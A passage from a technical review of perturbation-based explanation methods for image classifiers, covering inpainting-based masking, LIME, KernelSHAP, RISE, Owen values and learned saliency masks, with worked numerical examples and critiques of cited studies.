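| Superpixel's mean colour | 30.5 |
| DeepFill | 56.5 |

The older inpainter was less realistic than flat patches of colour as measured by FID, which counts against the argument that any inpainting keeps images close to ordinary photos. The test used a reimplementation of DeepFill, which may partly explain the result. FID also can't distinguish a good removal from no removal. An inpainter that perfectly rebuilt every hidden object would get an FID of almost zero but would be useless for explanation.

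The saliency metric is more relevant. The table gives averages over 100 photos, and ordinary LIME scored −1.625.

| Pixels added to the mask | LIME with DeepFill | LIME with LaMa (LILI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.637 | −1.766 |
| 3 | −1.699 | −1.816 |
| 5 | −1.647 | −1.733 |
| 8 | −1.744 | −1.692 |

LILI's best score beats LIME's by 0.19, equivalent to a box about 17% smaller with the same class score. Most of this gain comes from LaMa, which adds 0.14 without any widening. The best width is 3 pixels for LaMa and 8 for DeepFill, with no clear trend across widths. Scores for individual photos differ by more than 1, so the small gaps between widths could easily be chance. LILI ranked the band-aid first in the photo where every fixed colour had failed.

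LILI's explanations are slightly less repeatable than LIME's. With ten runs per photo, Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings agree, averaged 0.889 for LIME, 0.852 for LILI and 0.723 for LIME with DeepFill. The paper suggests that LILI is less repeatable than LIME because what LaMa paints in one superpixel depends on which others are hidden, and because widened superpixels overlap.

Agarwal and Nguyen found the opposite for DeepFill. The Spearman correlation between rankings from different runs was 0.667 with inpainting and 0.573 with grey for 50 superpixels, and 0.379 and 0.155 for 150. The two studies probably disagree because they compared inpainting with different baselines. Agarwal and Nguyen's version of LIME painted superpixels grey, and many of the grey images scored near zero regardless of which superpixels were hidden, which leaves LIME's regression little variation to fit.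 Lindl and colleagues used the mean colour, which often leaves the photo recognisable, and an explanation can be very repeatable because the replacement hardly hides anything.

The run times were modest: 4.4 seconds per explanation for LIME, 8.7 with DeepFill and 12.1 with LaMa, all on one graphics processor.

### Erasing whole objects

Diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step, can replace whole objects and take written instructions. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, tested a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photos of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They outlined the detected seals with SAM and painted over them with Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model. They compared four generators by eye and rejected LaMa because it often left unrealistic or incomplete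 fills on these photos.

After the seals were erased, the detector found nothing in 36 of 44 photos. The paper's mean confidence of 0.108 for the other eight can't be right, because only detections above 0.40 counted. The figure is consistent with an average over all 44 photos, counting those without detections as zero, which would put the eight at about 0.59. The average before the edit was 0.696. So erasing the seals either removed the detection or left its confidence nearly as high as before. The eight photos are worth checking, because either the fill still contained something like a seal or the detector had reacted to something else.

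Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also prompted Stable Diffusion to replace the seals with boats. Only 20 of the 44 edits produced a believable boat, and the detector labelled ten of those as seals. They conclude that the detector confuses the textures and outlines of boats and seals. But Stable Diffusion may have painted boats that look like seals, since it was filling a seal-shaped hole. The detector found nothing in one fill and reported a detection with a confidence of 0.45 in another that looked almost the same. The study used one fixed random seed throughout, so each result is based on a single random sample.

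The third test avoids the problem of feathers in the background by generating new scenes on a blank canvas, where the generator had no seal to copy from, and then pasting in the original seals. Of 660 such pictures, only 42 had no detection. The failure rate was highest for beaches, at 14 of 44. These figures may overstate the detector's success, because it sometimes marked clouds or studio equipment as seals, and a picture where it missed the real seal but marked a false one would still count as a success.

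Each edit took about 3 to 4.5 seconds. That is acceptable for one edit per photo, but LIME's 1,000 perturbed images would take at least 50 minutes.

### The generator's share of the result

Every score in these experiments depends on both the classifier and the generator, and a surprising attribution could come from either. *Back to the Baseline* shows two very different masks for the same photo, one of scattered pixels and one with a clear structure. A diffusion model filled both and produced nearly the same picture, so the deletion scores would be almost identical. Judged by those scores, the two explanations would seem equally good, although the generator had just restored what each mask removed.

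Repeating an experiment with a second inpainter gives some protection against results that depend on the choice of inpainter. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, removed objects from 307 photos to see how much descriptions by people and by 19 vision-language models changed. They made 1,306 edited versions with Nano Banana 2, Google's image editor, and had people check that the objects were gone. They then repeated the study of the models with an older inpainter of a different type. Their main result, that the models and people differ in which object matters most, held with both inpainters.

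Wen and colleagues also checked for changes outside the mask, which editing models can introduce. In one picture, removing a television also removed the pink glow on the wall behind it. Copying the original pixels back outside the mask would undo such changes, but here it would leave a glow with no source. Across all the pictures, changes outside the mask correlated only weakly with the size of the removed object (−0.166).

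### When the fill restores the evidence

A generator can also hide a region's importance by restoring the evidence that masking removed. *Back to the Baseline* uses the example of the husky that a classifier judges by the snow. If we mask part of the snow, a generator fills the gap with more snow. In the earlier example, covering the snow with a neutral patch lowered the "wolf" score from 0.90 to 0.15. With inpainting, the score would stay near 0.90, and the snow would get an attribution near zero. Masking the husky adds more snow, so the score might even rise. The paper raises this as an objection to deletion scores, but it applies equally to attributions.

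The near-zero result is correct for what the averaging formula measures, because one patch of snow gives the classifier almost no information beyond what the surrounding snow provides. But it is misleading as a measure of whether the classifier relies on snow.

For that question, the fill has to break the usual link between the region and its surroundings. A user can mask all the snow at once and ask for grass, or paste the husky into a separately generated meadow, since a husky on grass is still an ordinary photo. If the "wolf" score falls on grass and stays high on several different snowy backgrounds, the snow is the likely cause. The user can likewise replace the retriever's head with a Labrador's and then a poodle's, rather than accept the most plausible head for the scene. After checking that each picture shows the requested head, the user can record each score separately.

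## Scoring regions from many masked images

Replacing regions produces many perturbed images, each with a class score, and the user must combine these scores into one number per region, called an attribution. Several formulas do this, and they can disagree even when the classifier is simple and the scores contain no noise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The paper traces many such disagreements to assumptions that users rarely see, such as which perturbed images count as close to the original.

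### Removing one region at a time

The drop in the class score after hiding one region, u(D) − u(D without i), is also called the prediction difference. Wei, Chang and colleagues compute it for 200 SLIC superpixels per photo in *Explain Black-box Image Classifications Using Superpixel-based Interpretation*. They fill each superpixel with ten flat colours in turn and average the scores. They draw the colours from the photo itself, favouring common ones. When they used random colours instead, the map for a vulture marked most of the surrounding sky as evidence. The 2,000 runs took about three minutes per photo, compared with about 30 minutes for Zintgraf and colleagues' sliding patches.

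Like Zintgraf and colleagues, Wei and colleagues measure the drop in log odds. In a photo of a macaw, the bird's long tail counted in favour of "macaw" and its body counted against it, perhaps because many other birds have similar bodies.

A prediction difference only describes what happens when everything else stays visible. The user can select several superpixels to test together, but has to guess which groups are worth testing. Wei and colleagues report that groups of two to four took between 30 seconds and three minutes.

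### LIME's regression

LIME avoids this guesswork by hiding many regions at random. Garreau and Mardaoui describe its default procedure for images.

1. Draw 1,000 random masks. Each region stays visible with probability 1/2, independently of the others.
2. Run the classifier on each perturbed image i and record the class score y(i).
3. Give each image a weight π(i) that falls as more regions disappear.
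4. Fit a linear model with one coefficient β(j) per region.
5. Show the regions with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

The weight depends on the cosine distance δ between the mask and a mask that keeps everything:

π = exp(−δ²/(2ν²)), where δ = 1 − √(fraction of regions kept)

The kernel width ν is 0.25. An image that keeps 90% of its regions has a weight of 0.98, one that keeps half has 0.50, and one that keeps 10% has 0.02. The fitting step finds the coefficients that minimise

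Σ π(i)·(y(i) − β₀ − Σ β(j)·z(i,j))² + λ·Σ β(j)²

Here z(i,j) is 1 if image i keeps region j and 0 if it doesn't, and β₀ is a constant. The last term is a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. With the default λ of 1 and 1,000 images, it shrinks them by less than 1%.

LIME's default masks aren't very local, even though the "L" stands for "local". When an image has 100 regions, about 96% of the masks keep between 40 and 60 of them, and the weights of the resulting images range only from 0.34 to 0.67. The coefficients therefore describe how the classifier responds to photos with about half their content missing.

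Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients settle near fixed values as the number of perturbed images grows. These values have a simple form if the kernel is so wide that every image has nearly the same weight:

β(j) = 2·(E[f | z(j) = 1] − E[f])

E[f] is the average score over all random masks, and E[f | z(j) = 1] is the average over the masks that leave region j visible. Since each region is visible half the time, the formula equals the average score with the region visible minus the average score with it hidden. A region that lowers the score on average gets a negative coefficient.

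### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

A Shapley value also averages a region's effect over different combinations of the others, but with different weights. For d regions it is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d!]·(u(S with i) − u(S))

The sum runs over every set S of regions that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The factor in square brackets is the share of all orderings of the regions in which exactly those in S come before i.

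Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a regression like LIME's gives exactly these values if it has no ridge penalty and uses the right weights. Their method, KernelSHAP, gives a perturbed image that keeps the set S a weight of

π(S) = (d − 1)/(C(d,|S|)·|S|·(d − |S|))

C(d,|S|) is the number of sets of size |S|. The weight is infinite for the fully hidden image and for the original, so the linear model must match the classifier exactly on both. The attributions therefore add up to u(D) − u(nothing), the difference between the original score and the score with every region hidden.

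KernelSHAP concentrates on masked images that LIME almost never generates. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for Shapley values, the package always includes the image with every region kept and the one with every region hidden, then samples the rest in proportion to their weights. With 50 regions, about 23% of the sampled images would keep or hide exactly one region, and only 10% would keep between 20 and 30, compared with 88% for LIME.

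The argument for Shapley weights is that they alone satisfy three conditions. The attributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a region's attribution must not fall if the classifier changes so that the region adds at least as much as before in every combination. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's default settings were chosen by rule of thumb and break the first condition, the third, or both. Other weights aren't necessarily mistakes, though. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that several choices lead to other well-known ways of dividing credit. The wide-kernel LIME formula, for instance, gives the Banzhaf value from voting theory, which counts every combination of the other regions equally.

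Regression also makes good use of a limited number of runs. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) tested it on two decision trees, one using ten features and one using only three out of 100. For both trees, regression estimated the Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over a sample of orders.

### RISE

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, needs no regression. A pixel's attribution is the average score over the random masks that keep it:

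R(pixel) = E[f | pixel visible] ≈ Σ f(i)·M(i,pixel)/(N·E[M])

N is the number of masks, f(i) is the score with mask i, M(i,pixel) is the mask's value at that pixel, and E[M] is the average mask value. Each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid in which each cell is on with probability 1/2. RISE enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with smooth transitions between cells, then crops a 224 by 224 region at a random position. The grid's position therefore varies between masks, so the final map doesn't depend on one fixed set of cell boundaries.

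The same average also works for fixed regions, where it is closely related to LIME. In the wide-kernel formula, LIME's coefficient is twice the difference between the region's RISE score and the average score. The average score is the same for every region, so both methods would rank the regions identically if they used the same all-or-nothing masks. However, LIME gives an irrelevant region zero, whereas RISE gives it the average score, so a RISE value means little without the rest of the map for comparison.

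On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727. LIME had 0.122 and 0.694, and a sliding grey square had 0.142 and 0.662. But RISE used 8,000 masks per photo, while LIME used only 1,000. Petsiuk and colleagues show some noisy maps, which they attribute partly to sampling. Repeating the test three times changed the deletion score by only about 0.0005, but that score is an average over the whole validation set, where the noise in individual maps mostly cancels out.

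### Two classifiers worked by hand

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "dog walker" if a dog, a leash and a person are all visible, and 0 otherwise. Only one of the eight combinations of visible and masked objects scores 1.

- Hiding any one region lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each prediction difference is 1.
- With the dog visible, one of the four combinations of leash and person scores 1, so the average is 1/4. The average over all eight combinations is 1/8. LIME with a wide kernel therefore gives 2·(1/4 − 1/8) = 1/4.
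- If we add the regions one at a time, the dog raises the score only when it comes last, which happens in two of the six orders. Its Shapley value is 1/3.
- The RISE score is 1/4, the average with the dog visible.

A second classifier outputs 1 for "retriever" if at least one of two retrievers is visible, and 0 otherwise. Hiding either dog alone leaves the score at 1, so both prediction differences are 0. The score is always 1 when a given dog is visible and averages 3/4 over all four combinations of visible and hidden dogs, so LIME gives each dog 2·(1 − 3/4) = 1/2. Revealing a dog raises the score by 1 only if that dog is revealed first, which happens in one of the two possible orders, so its Shapley value is also 1/2.

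| Attribution of each region | All three needed | Either of two enough |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 1 | 0 |
| LIME, wide kernel | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| RISE | 1/4 | 1 |
| RISE for an irrelevant region | 1/8 | 3/4 |

Every number in the table is correct, but the methods measure different things. A prediction difference of 1 means that the prediction is lost without the region, and 0 means that it isn't. LIME's 1/4 means that revealing the region in a randomly masked photo raises the score by 1/4 on average. The Shapley value of 1/3 is the region's share of a total score of 1, split equally because all three regions have the same role.

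The prediction differences add up to 3 for the dog walker and 0 for the retrievers, while the Shapley values add up to 1 for each photo. LIME's linear model predicts a score of 0.5 for the complete dog-walker photo and 1.25 for the complete retriever photo, although the classifier gives both a score of 1. The prediction difference, LIME's coefficient and the Shapley value would all be equal if each region added a fixed amount to the score regardless of the others, as in any linear model.

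The table's LIME values are also for a wide kernel. With the default width and only three regions, each part of the dog walker gets 0.55 instead of 0.25. If the two retrievers are the only regions, each gets about 0.001, almost the same as its prediction difference. The default kernel gives values close to the wide kernel's when the photo has many regions. With 100 regions, each part of the dog walker gets about 0.26 and each retriever about 0.49. LIME's coefficients for a handful of object segments therefore can't be compared with those for a hundred superpixels.

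### A shape that crosses several regions

The dog-walker calculation also shows what happens when a segmentation cuts up a single object. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is brighter than a threshold. If the whole shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and the rest get 0. If it crosses p superpixels, with black as the replacement and a wide kernel, each of them gets about

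1/2^(p−1)

The reason is that revealing one piece matters only if the other p − 1 are already visible, which happens with probability 1/2^(p−1). Five runs of LIME on a handwritten digit, each using 1,000 images, closely matched this prediction.

The size of each piece doesn't affect the score. If 99% of the shape lies in one superpixel and a sliver extends into the next, each gets 1/2, because hiding the sliver is enough to switch off the detector. The first superpixel loses half its credit because the boundary is off by a few pixels. A real classifier would probably tolerate a missing sliver, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

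The total credit also shrinks when there are more than two pieces. Three pieces get 0.25 each, or 0.75 together, and ten get about 0.002 each, or 0.02 together. About one in 1,000 random images would show all ten pieces, so LIME would have almost nothing to fit. The ten Shapley values would be 0.1 each and still add up to 1, but estimating them also requires images in which nearly all the pieces are visible.

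### Gradients instead of masks

Garreau and Mardaoui also connected LIME to integrated gradients, a method that uses the network's gradients. It moves in small steps from the replacement image to the original and averages the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel along the way. It then multiplies this average by the difference between the pixel's original and replacement values. If the score changes almost linearly between the two images, the sum of these products over a superpixel should be close to LIME's coefficient for that superpixel.

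They tested this on 1,000 images per dataset by comparing the five superpixels to which each method gave the largest positive values. The table gives the Jaccard coefficient, calculated from the number of superpixels rather than their area.

| Network | Images | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| Three deeper networks | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 to 0.81 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.43 |
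| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 0.35 |

Two random lists would have an overlap of about 0.05, so the agreement is more than chance, but on ImageNet the two methods typically share only two or three of their five superpixels. Integrated gradients can't replace LIME on such networks, although they need only 20 gradient computations instead of 1,000 runs. They also fail completely on classifiers whose output changes in jumps, such as random forests, because the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

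Two other methods use gradients to score regions without masking anything. Hartley and colleagues describe XRAI as scoring superpixels from several overlapping segmentations by their integrated gradients. Their own method, SWAG, averages gradients within each superpixel and needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Because SWAG uses the absolute size of each gradient, it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Neither method directly shows what the classifier would output if a region were missing.

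### Why repeated runs disagree

*Green LIME* (2025) describes instability as the most frequent criticism of LIME. Each run draws new random masks, so it fits the linear model to different data. Fixing the random seed makes the runs identical, but they all repeat the same sampling error.

If LIME weights all n perturbed images equally, the standard error of one coefficient is about 2s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores around the linear model's predictions. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many images. With s = 0.2 and n = 1,000, the standard error is about 0.013. If two regions have true coefficients of 0.03 and 0.02, LIME will then rank them in the wrong order in about 29% of runs. This falls to about 13% with 4,000 images and 1% with 16,000.

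A region with a true coefficient of 0.30 would still rank first every time. How unstable LIME looks therefore depends on how many of the top-ranked regions are compared. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 ImageNet photos and compared the 20 highest-ranked regions. The Jaccard coefficient was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 perturbed images, so two runs shared about 11 of their 20 regions. LIME's runs agreed much better in *Inpainting Insights*, partly because it compared only the ten superpixels with the largest average coefficients. A list of 20 usually includes many regions with little influence, and which of these appear is a matter of chance.

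*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* uses the rank correlation between runs to measure noise in the whole ranking. The standard deviation of each coefficient across runs shows which regions the noise affects. If the coefficients of two regions differ by less than their standard deviations, it is safer to treat the regions as tied.

### Drawing better masks

More images always help, but they help very slowly with photos whose perturbed versions all score about the same. In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) give the example of a hyena photo that a ResNet-50 recognised with 99.5% confidence. With 50 superpixels, the scores of the 1,000 perturbed images varied enough for LIME to find the important superpixels. As the number of superpixels increased to 200, the scores became almost uniform, and so did the coefficients.

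Part of the reason is that random masks become more alike as the number of regions grows. With 50 regions, about 95% of masks keep between 36% and 64% of them, while with 200 the range is 43% to 57%. Smaller superpixels also make the holes smaller and more spread out, so almost every mask damages every part of the animal. If the classifier scores all these masked photos near zero, the linear model has no differences in score to fit.

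Stratified sampling forces the masks to vary more. For each image, Rashid and colleagues first draw a number q between 0 and 1, then keep each region with probability q. Every number of visible regions from 0 to k is then equally likely. To keep the result comparable with ordinary LIME, they multiply the weight of an image with i visible regions by

(k + 1)·C(k,i)/2^k

On 150 ImageNet photos, the sampled scores covered much more of the range between zero and the original score. The coefficients also varied more from region to region, and the linear model fitted better on average. For the hyena, the map highlighted the same spot at all four superpixel counts.

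The correction factor removes much of this gain, however. With 50 regions, an image that keeps 45 of them gets a factor about 60 million times smaller than one that keeps 25, so the images closest to the original hardly affect the fit. By the usual formula for unequal weights, 1,000 stratified images would contain about as much information as 250 ordinary ones. Sampling noise also increases the variation between coefficients, so greater variation doesn't prove that an explanation is better. Rashid and colleagues measured the range of scores, the variation of the coefficients and the fit, none of which shows how well separate runs agree. They mention giving every number of visible regions equal weight as an alternative but didn't test it.

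Tan and colleagues propose a different remedy, called GLIME. One version of it draws each mask with a probability proportional to its weight, so that every image counts equally, whereas LIME draws masks evenly and then gives most of them low weights. In theory, this version approaches the same coefficients as LIME with far fewer images. In their experiment with a kernel width of 0.25, GLIME was stable with 200 to 400 images.

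Their explanation of why LIME is unstable depends on an unusual weight, exp(−h/ν²), where h is the number of hidden regions and ν is the kernel width. With ν = 0.25 and 10 of 20 regions hidden, this weight is about 10^−70, so the ridge penalty overwhelms the data. With the cosine distance in LIME's default settings, the same image has a weight of 0.50 and the penalty has little effect. The stability of the new version is also questionable. Their formula keeps each region with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/ν²)), so at the same width a given region is hidden about once in nine million draws. Nearly all of the 400 images would be the unaltered photo, so repeated runs would agree without revealing anything about the regions.

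At a width of 1, the formula keeps each region with probability 0.73, which is a more useful test. Tan and colleagues report that GLIME still needs fewer images than LIME at wider settings. There would be little to gain with the cosine weights, which are so similar that 1,000 weighted images are equivalent to about 970 equally weighted ones. Another version of GLIME adds Gaussian noise to the original image instead of hiding regions, so it measures the response to small changes rather than to a missing region.

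*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, lists further remedies. S-LIME estimates how many perturbed images a stable explanation needs, and MPS-LIME samples groups of neighbouring superpixels. SLICE replaces superpixels with a blur that adapts to the image.

### Shapley values over a hierarchy of regions

We can also save runs by arranging the regions in a tree and allowing only some of the combinations. Suppose the retriever photo first splits into the dog and the background, then the dog splits into head and body, and the background into lawn and owner. While we score the head and the body, the lawn and the owner are either both visible or both masked. The resulting attribution is the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups.

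In the example, the head's Owen value is the average of four differences. The score with only the lawn and owner visible is also assumed to be 0.02.

| Background | Body | Score without head | Score with head | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Hidden | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Hidden | Visible | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Visible | Hidden | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Visible | Visible | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

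The average is 0.64. The same eight scores give the body 0.17 and the whole background −0.015, and the three values add up to 0.79, the fall in score when everything is hidden. If the background's total is small enough to ignore, it need not be split. With four regions, leaving it whole only reduces the number of images from 16 to eight, but the reduction grows quickly with more regions. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) calculate in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* that arranging 50 features in three levels of 2, 5 and 5 reduces the number of combinations from 2^50, about 10^15, to 4,096.

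The tree also changes the attributions. Suppose a photo contains three retrievers and any one of them is enough for the prediction. Their Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the tree puts two of them in one group and the third in another, each group gets 1/2. The two grouped dogs then get 1/4 each and the third gets 1/2, even though all three affect the prediction equally.

SHAP's standard tool for images builds its tree by repeatedly cutting the photo into rectangles. ShapBPT (Rashid and colleagues, 2026) uses a colour-based tree instead, which needs fewer cuts to isolate an object. The number of classifier runs for a complete tree grows as 4 to the power of its depth, so each level makes a large difference. In seven experiments covering classification, object detection and other tasks, the colour tree did better than rectangles overall, and 100 runs were enough to beat most of the other methods.

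The comparison with LIME is less fair, because LIME had only five perturbed images per superpixel. One of the seven experiments also used an artificial classifier whose score was the visible fraction of the object, which favours regions that follow outlines. Twenty participants ranked the maps by helpfulness, and ShapBPT's map came first in 51% of the 80 rankings, against 10% for LIME and 6% for rectangles. As with the earlier user studies, people may simply prefer clean outlines.

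Zhou and colleagues' O-Shap builds its tree from the classifier's responses. It starts with segments bounded by sharp edges, measures the score with only one segment visible, and merges neighbours with similar scores. On ImageNet photos with a ResNet-50, its maps overlapped hand-drawn object outlines more than ordinary SHAP's did (0.338 against 0.278), but matched bounding boxes less well (0.471 against 0.615). Both measures compare the map with a person's idea of the object. The merging rule can also miss evidence that works only in combination. In the dog-walker example, the dog, the leash and the person each score 0 alone, the same as an empty patch of lawn, so the rule could merge any of them with the lawn.

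## Finding the smallest region that decides the prediction

A ranking of regions doesn't show how many of them the prediction needs. LIME usually displays the top five, whether the classifier needs one or ten. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, tested rankings from LIME and from SHAP, a tool that estimates Shapley values, on 100 photos of cats. In each photo, they hid the highest-ranked segments, as many as their own method had needed to change the label. The label changed in only 49% of the tests with LIME and 62% with SHAP.

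The alternative is to search directly for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction, or the smallest region that is enough to preserve it. Fong and Vedaldi called these searches the deletion game and the preservation game, and wrote each as an objective that an optimiser can minimise.

### The two objectives

Their mask doesn't follow superpixels or a grid. Every mask value m(u) can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the optimiser adjusts all of them together. In the deletion game it minimises

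λ·Σ(1 − m(u)) + f(m)

and in the preservation game

λ·Σ m(u) − f(m)

Here f(m) is the class score of the perturbed image. In the first objective, the sum measures how much the mask hides, λ sets the penalty for hiding it, and the second term decreases as the class score decreases. In the second objective, the sum measures how much stays visible, and the minus sign favors a high class score.

The choice of smallest region depends on the penalty λ. In the retriever photo, the score is 0.80 with everything visible, 0.25 without the head, and 0.02 without the head and body. The table gives the deletion objective for three values of λ.

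| Price per hidden region | Hide nothing | Hide the head | Hide the head and body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.22 |

The lowest value in each row identifies the chosen region, which is the head and body at the first penalty, the head alone at the second, and empty at the third.

A mask with hundreds of adjustable values has too many possible settings to compare this way. Fong and Vedaldi use gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each mask value would affect the objective, then adjusts all the values slightly to lower it. They call the classifier a black box, but unlike LIME, their method needs the classifier's gradients.

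### Masks that exploit the network

A plain search often finds a mask that confuses the network without hiding what it relies on. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and the network stopped recognising the cup. In another, the mask left a pole in place and drew sharp marks in the sky behind it. A network trained on ordinary photos can respond to such patterns in almost any way, so an optimiser free to shape the mask in fine detail can usually find one that lowers the score.

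Four safeguards make these patterns harder to produce.

- The mask has only 28 by 28 values. The method enlarges it eightfold to 224 by 224 pixels and smooths it with a Gaussian of σ = 5 pixels, which leaves no room for fine lines.
- A total-variation penalty charges for differences between neighbouring mask values.
- At each step, the method shifts the image and the mask relative to each other by a random 0 to 3 pixels. A pattern that works only in one exact position then loses its effect.
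- The replacement is a blur with σ₀ = 10, which leaves less room for sharp contrasts.

With the first three safeguards, the deletion objective becomes

λ₁·Σ(1 − m(u)) + λ₂·Σ|∇m(u)|^β + average of f over the random shifts

where ∇m(u) is the change in the mask from one point to the next. The exponent β is 3, so a jump from 0 to 1 between neighbours costs 1. The same change in four equal steps costs 4 × 0.25³, or about 0.06. The penalty therefore favours broad areas with soft edges and makes speckled masks expensive.

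Fong and Vedaldi set λ₁ to 0.0001 and λ₂ to 0.01 and run the optimiser for 300 steps. It starts from the smallest circle in the middle of the image that achieves 99% of the drop in score from blurring the whole photo. If the first sum runs over the 784 values of the small mask, as the formula suggests, the penalty for hiding the entire photo is only 0.078. Smoothness aside, hiding one more value then improves the objective whenever it lowers the score by more than 0.0001.

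The penalties alone don't guarantee a sensible mask. The paper lists the same λ₁, λ₂ and β for the mask with marks in the sky. That mask used a constant colour instead of blur, which suggests that much of a mask's quality depends on the choice of replacement.

### What the learned masks found

In a photo of chocolate sauce, the mask covered the spoon but not the jar. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred each by hand and found that the spoon mattered more to the prediction. They saw more spoons than jars in some of the training photos for this class, so the network had probably learned to associate spoons with the label.

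They used the same kind of check to decide between two maps of a truck. A gradient-based method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the score. Blurring a box placed according to the learned mask lowered the score sharply.

They also tested the hypothesis that animals' faces matter more than their feet. On 3,558 photos of 76 kinds of animal, they compared the average mask value around the eyes with that around the feet. The eyes had the lower value, meaning more blur, in all 76 classes. The value at the feet was 3.82 times the value at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison.

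The 5,000-photo retest with blur, noise and a constant colour used smoothed, on-off versions of the masks, so its result can't have depended on their fine details. In another test, Fong and Vedaldi drew the tightest box around the highlighted area, blurred everything inside it, and measured suppression:

(original score − new score)/(original score − score of the fully blurred photo)

If the fully blurred retriever photo scored 0.01, a drop from 0.80 to 0.25 would be a suppression of 0.55/0.79, or 70%. The learned masks gave the smallest boxes on average at 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% suppression. The comparison favours them somewhat, because they were optimised to suppress this network's score with this kind of blur.

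Masking can also reverse some adversarial attacks. An adversarial image is a photo with faint added noise that makes a network give the wrong label. Fong and Vedaldi computed a mask for the wrong label of each of 5,000 such images, then applied it. The network gave 40.6% of the masked images the same label it had given the clean photo.

The masks did less well at locating objects. Their localisation error was 43.1% to 44.0%, depending on the method used to turn the map into a box, compared with 46.3% for a box always placed in the centre and 38.7% for the best gradient-based method. In the pointing test, the mask's strongest point fell on an object of the right class in 37.5% of cases, compared with 45.4% for plain occlusion with blurred circles.

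Fong and Vedaldi didn't expect to do well on these tests, because the smallest decisive part needn't cover the object, and highlighting a spoon counts as a miss when the label is "chocolate sauce". They also found that the method gives poor maps for very small objects, which they attribute to the size and smoothness penalties used to guard against artefacts.

They argue that the pointing results still support looking for the smallest strongly suppressive region. Their evidence is a variant of occlusion that tries circles of various sizes, keeps the most suppressive tenth, and points to the smallest of those. It scored 42.3%, better than the learned mask but worse than the 45.4% for circles of one fixed size. The test therefore supports blur better than it supports choosing the smallest region.

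### Regions that hold the score down

Kang, Jung and Lee (2019), in *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models*, reverse the search and look for a small region whose blurring raises the class score. In a photo where the class was "abaya", a long garment worn by Muslim women, the mask covered a moustache.

With only the size and smoothness penalties, repeated runs gave different masks. Kang and colleagues suspect the softmax, because a class's probability rises if its own logit goes up or if the others go down, and different runs may rely on different changes. They therefore add a term that fixes either the average logit of the other classes, so that the search finds what makes the photo a poor example of the class, or the logit of the class itself, so that it finds evidence for rival classes. For the class "mobile home", the first version marked the windows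 and the second marked parts of a truck.

On 1,000 ImageNet photos, blurring these regions, which covered less than 4% of the image, closed about 49% of the gap between VGG-19's score for the top class and 1. Such a large gain from so little blur could partly be an artefact. Kang and colleagues don't report retesting the masks with a second type of replacement, which would help rule this out.

### A network that predicts the mask

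Hundreds of optimisation steps per photo are too slow for video. Dabkowski and Gal instead train a second network to draw the mask in one pass, at more than 100 images per second. They combine both games in one objective:

λ₁·TV(m) + λ₂·AV(m) − log f(m) + λ₃·f(1 − m)^λ₄

TV is the total variation and AV is the average mask value. The third term is small when the chosen region alone gives a high score, and the fourth is small when the rest of the photo gives a low one. The exponent λ₄ is 0.3, so lowering the latter score still reduces the objective substantially when the score is already low. With λ₃ = 5, reducing f(1 − m) from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the objective by 0.63, compared with only 0.045 if the exponent were 1.

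*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) treats the third and fourth terms as separate components, so a method can use either or both. Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game, for example, uses only the score of what remains after a region is removed.

The masking network was trained on 250,000 photos and took a photo and a class as input. At first it ignored the class and always masked the most prominent object. Dabkowski and Gal fixed this by giving it a class that wasn't in the photo in 30% of training examples and rewarding an empty mask in those cases. They also chose the replacement at random, using a blur half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, so the network couldn't specialise in patterns that work with only one of them.

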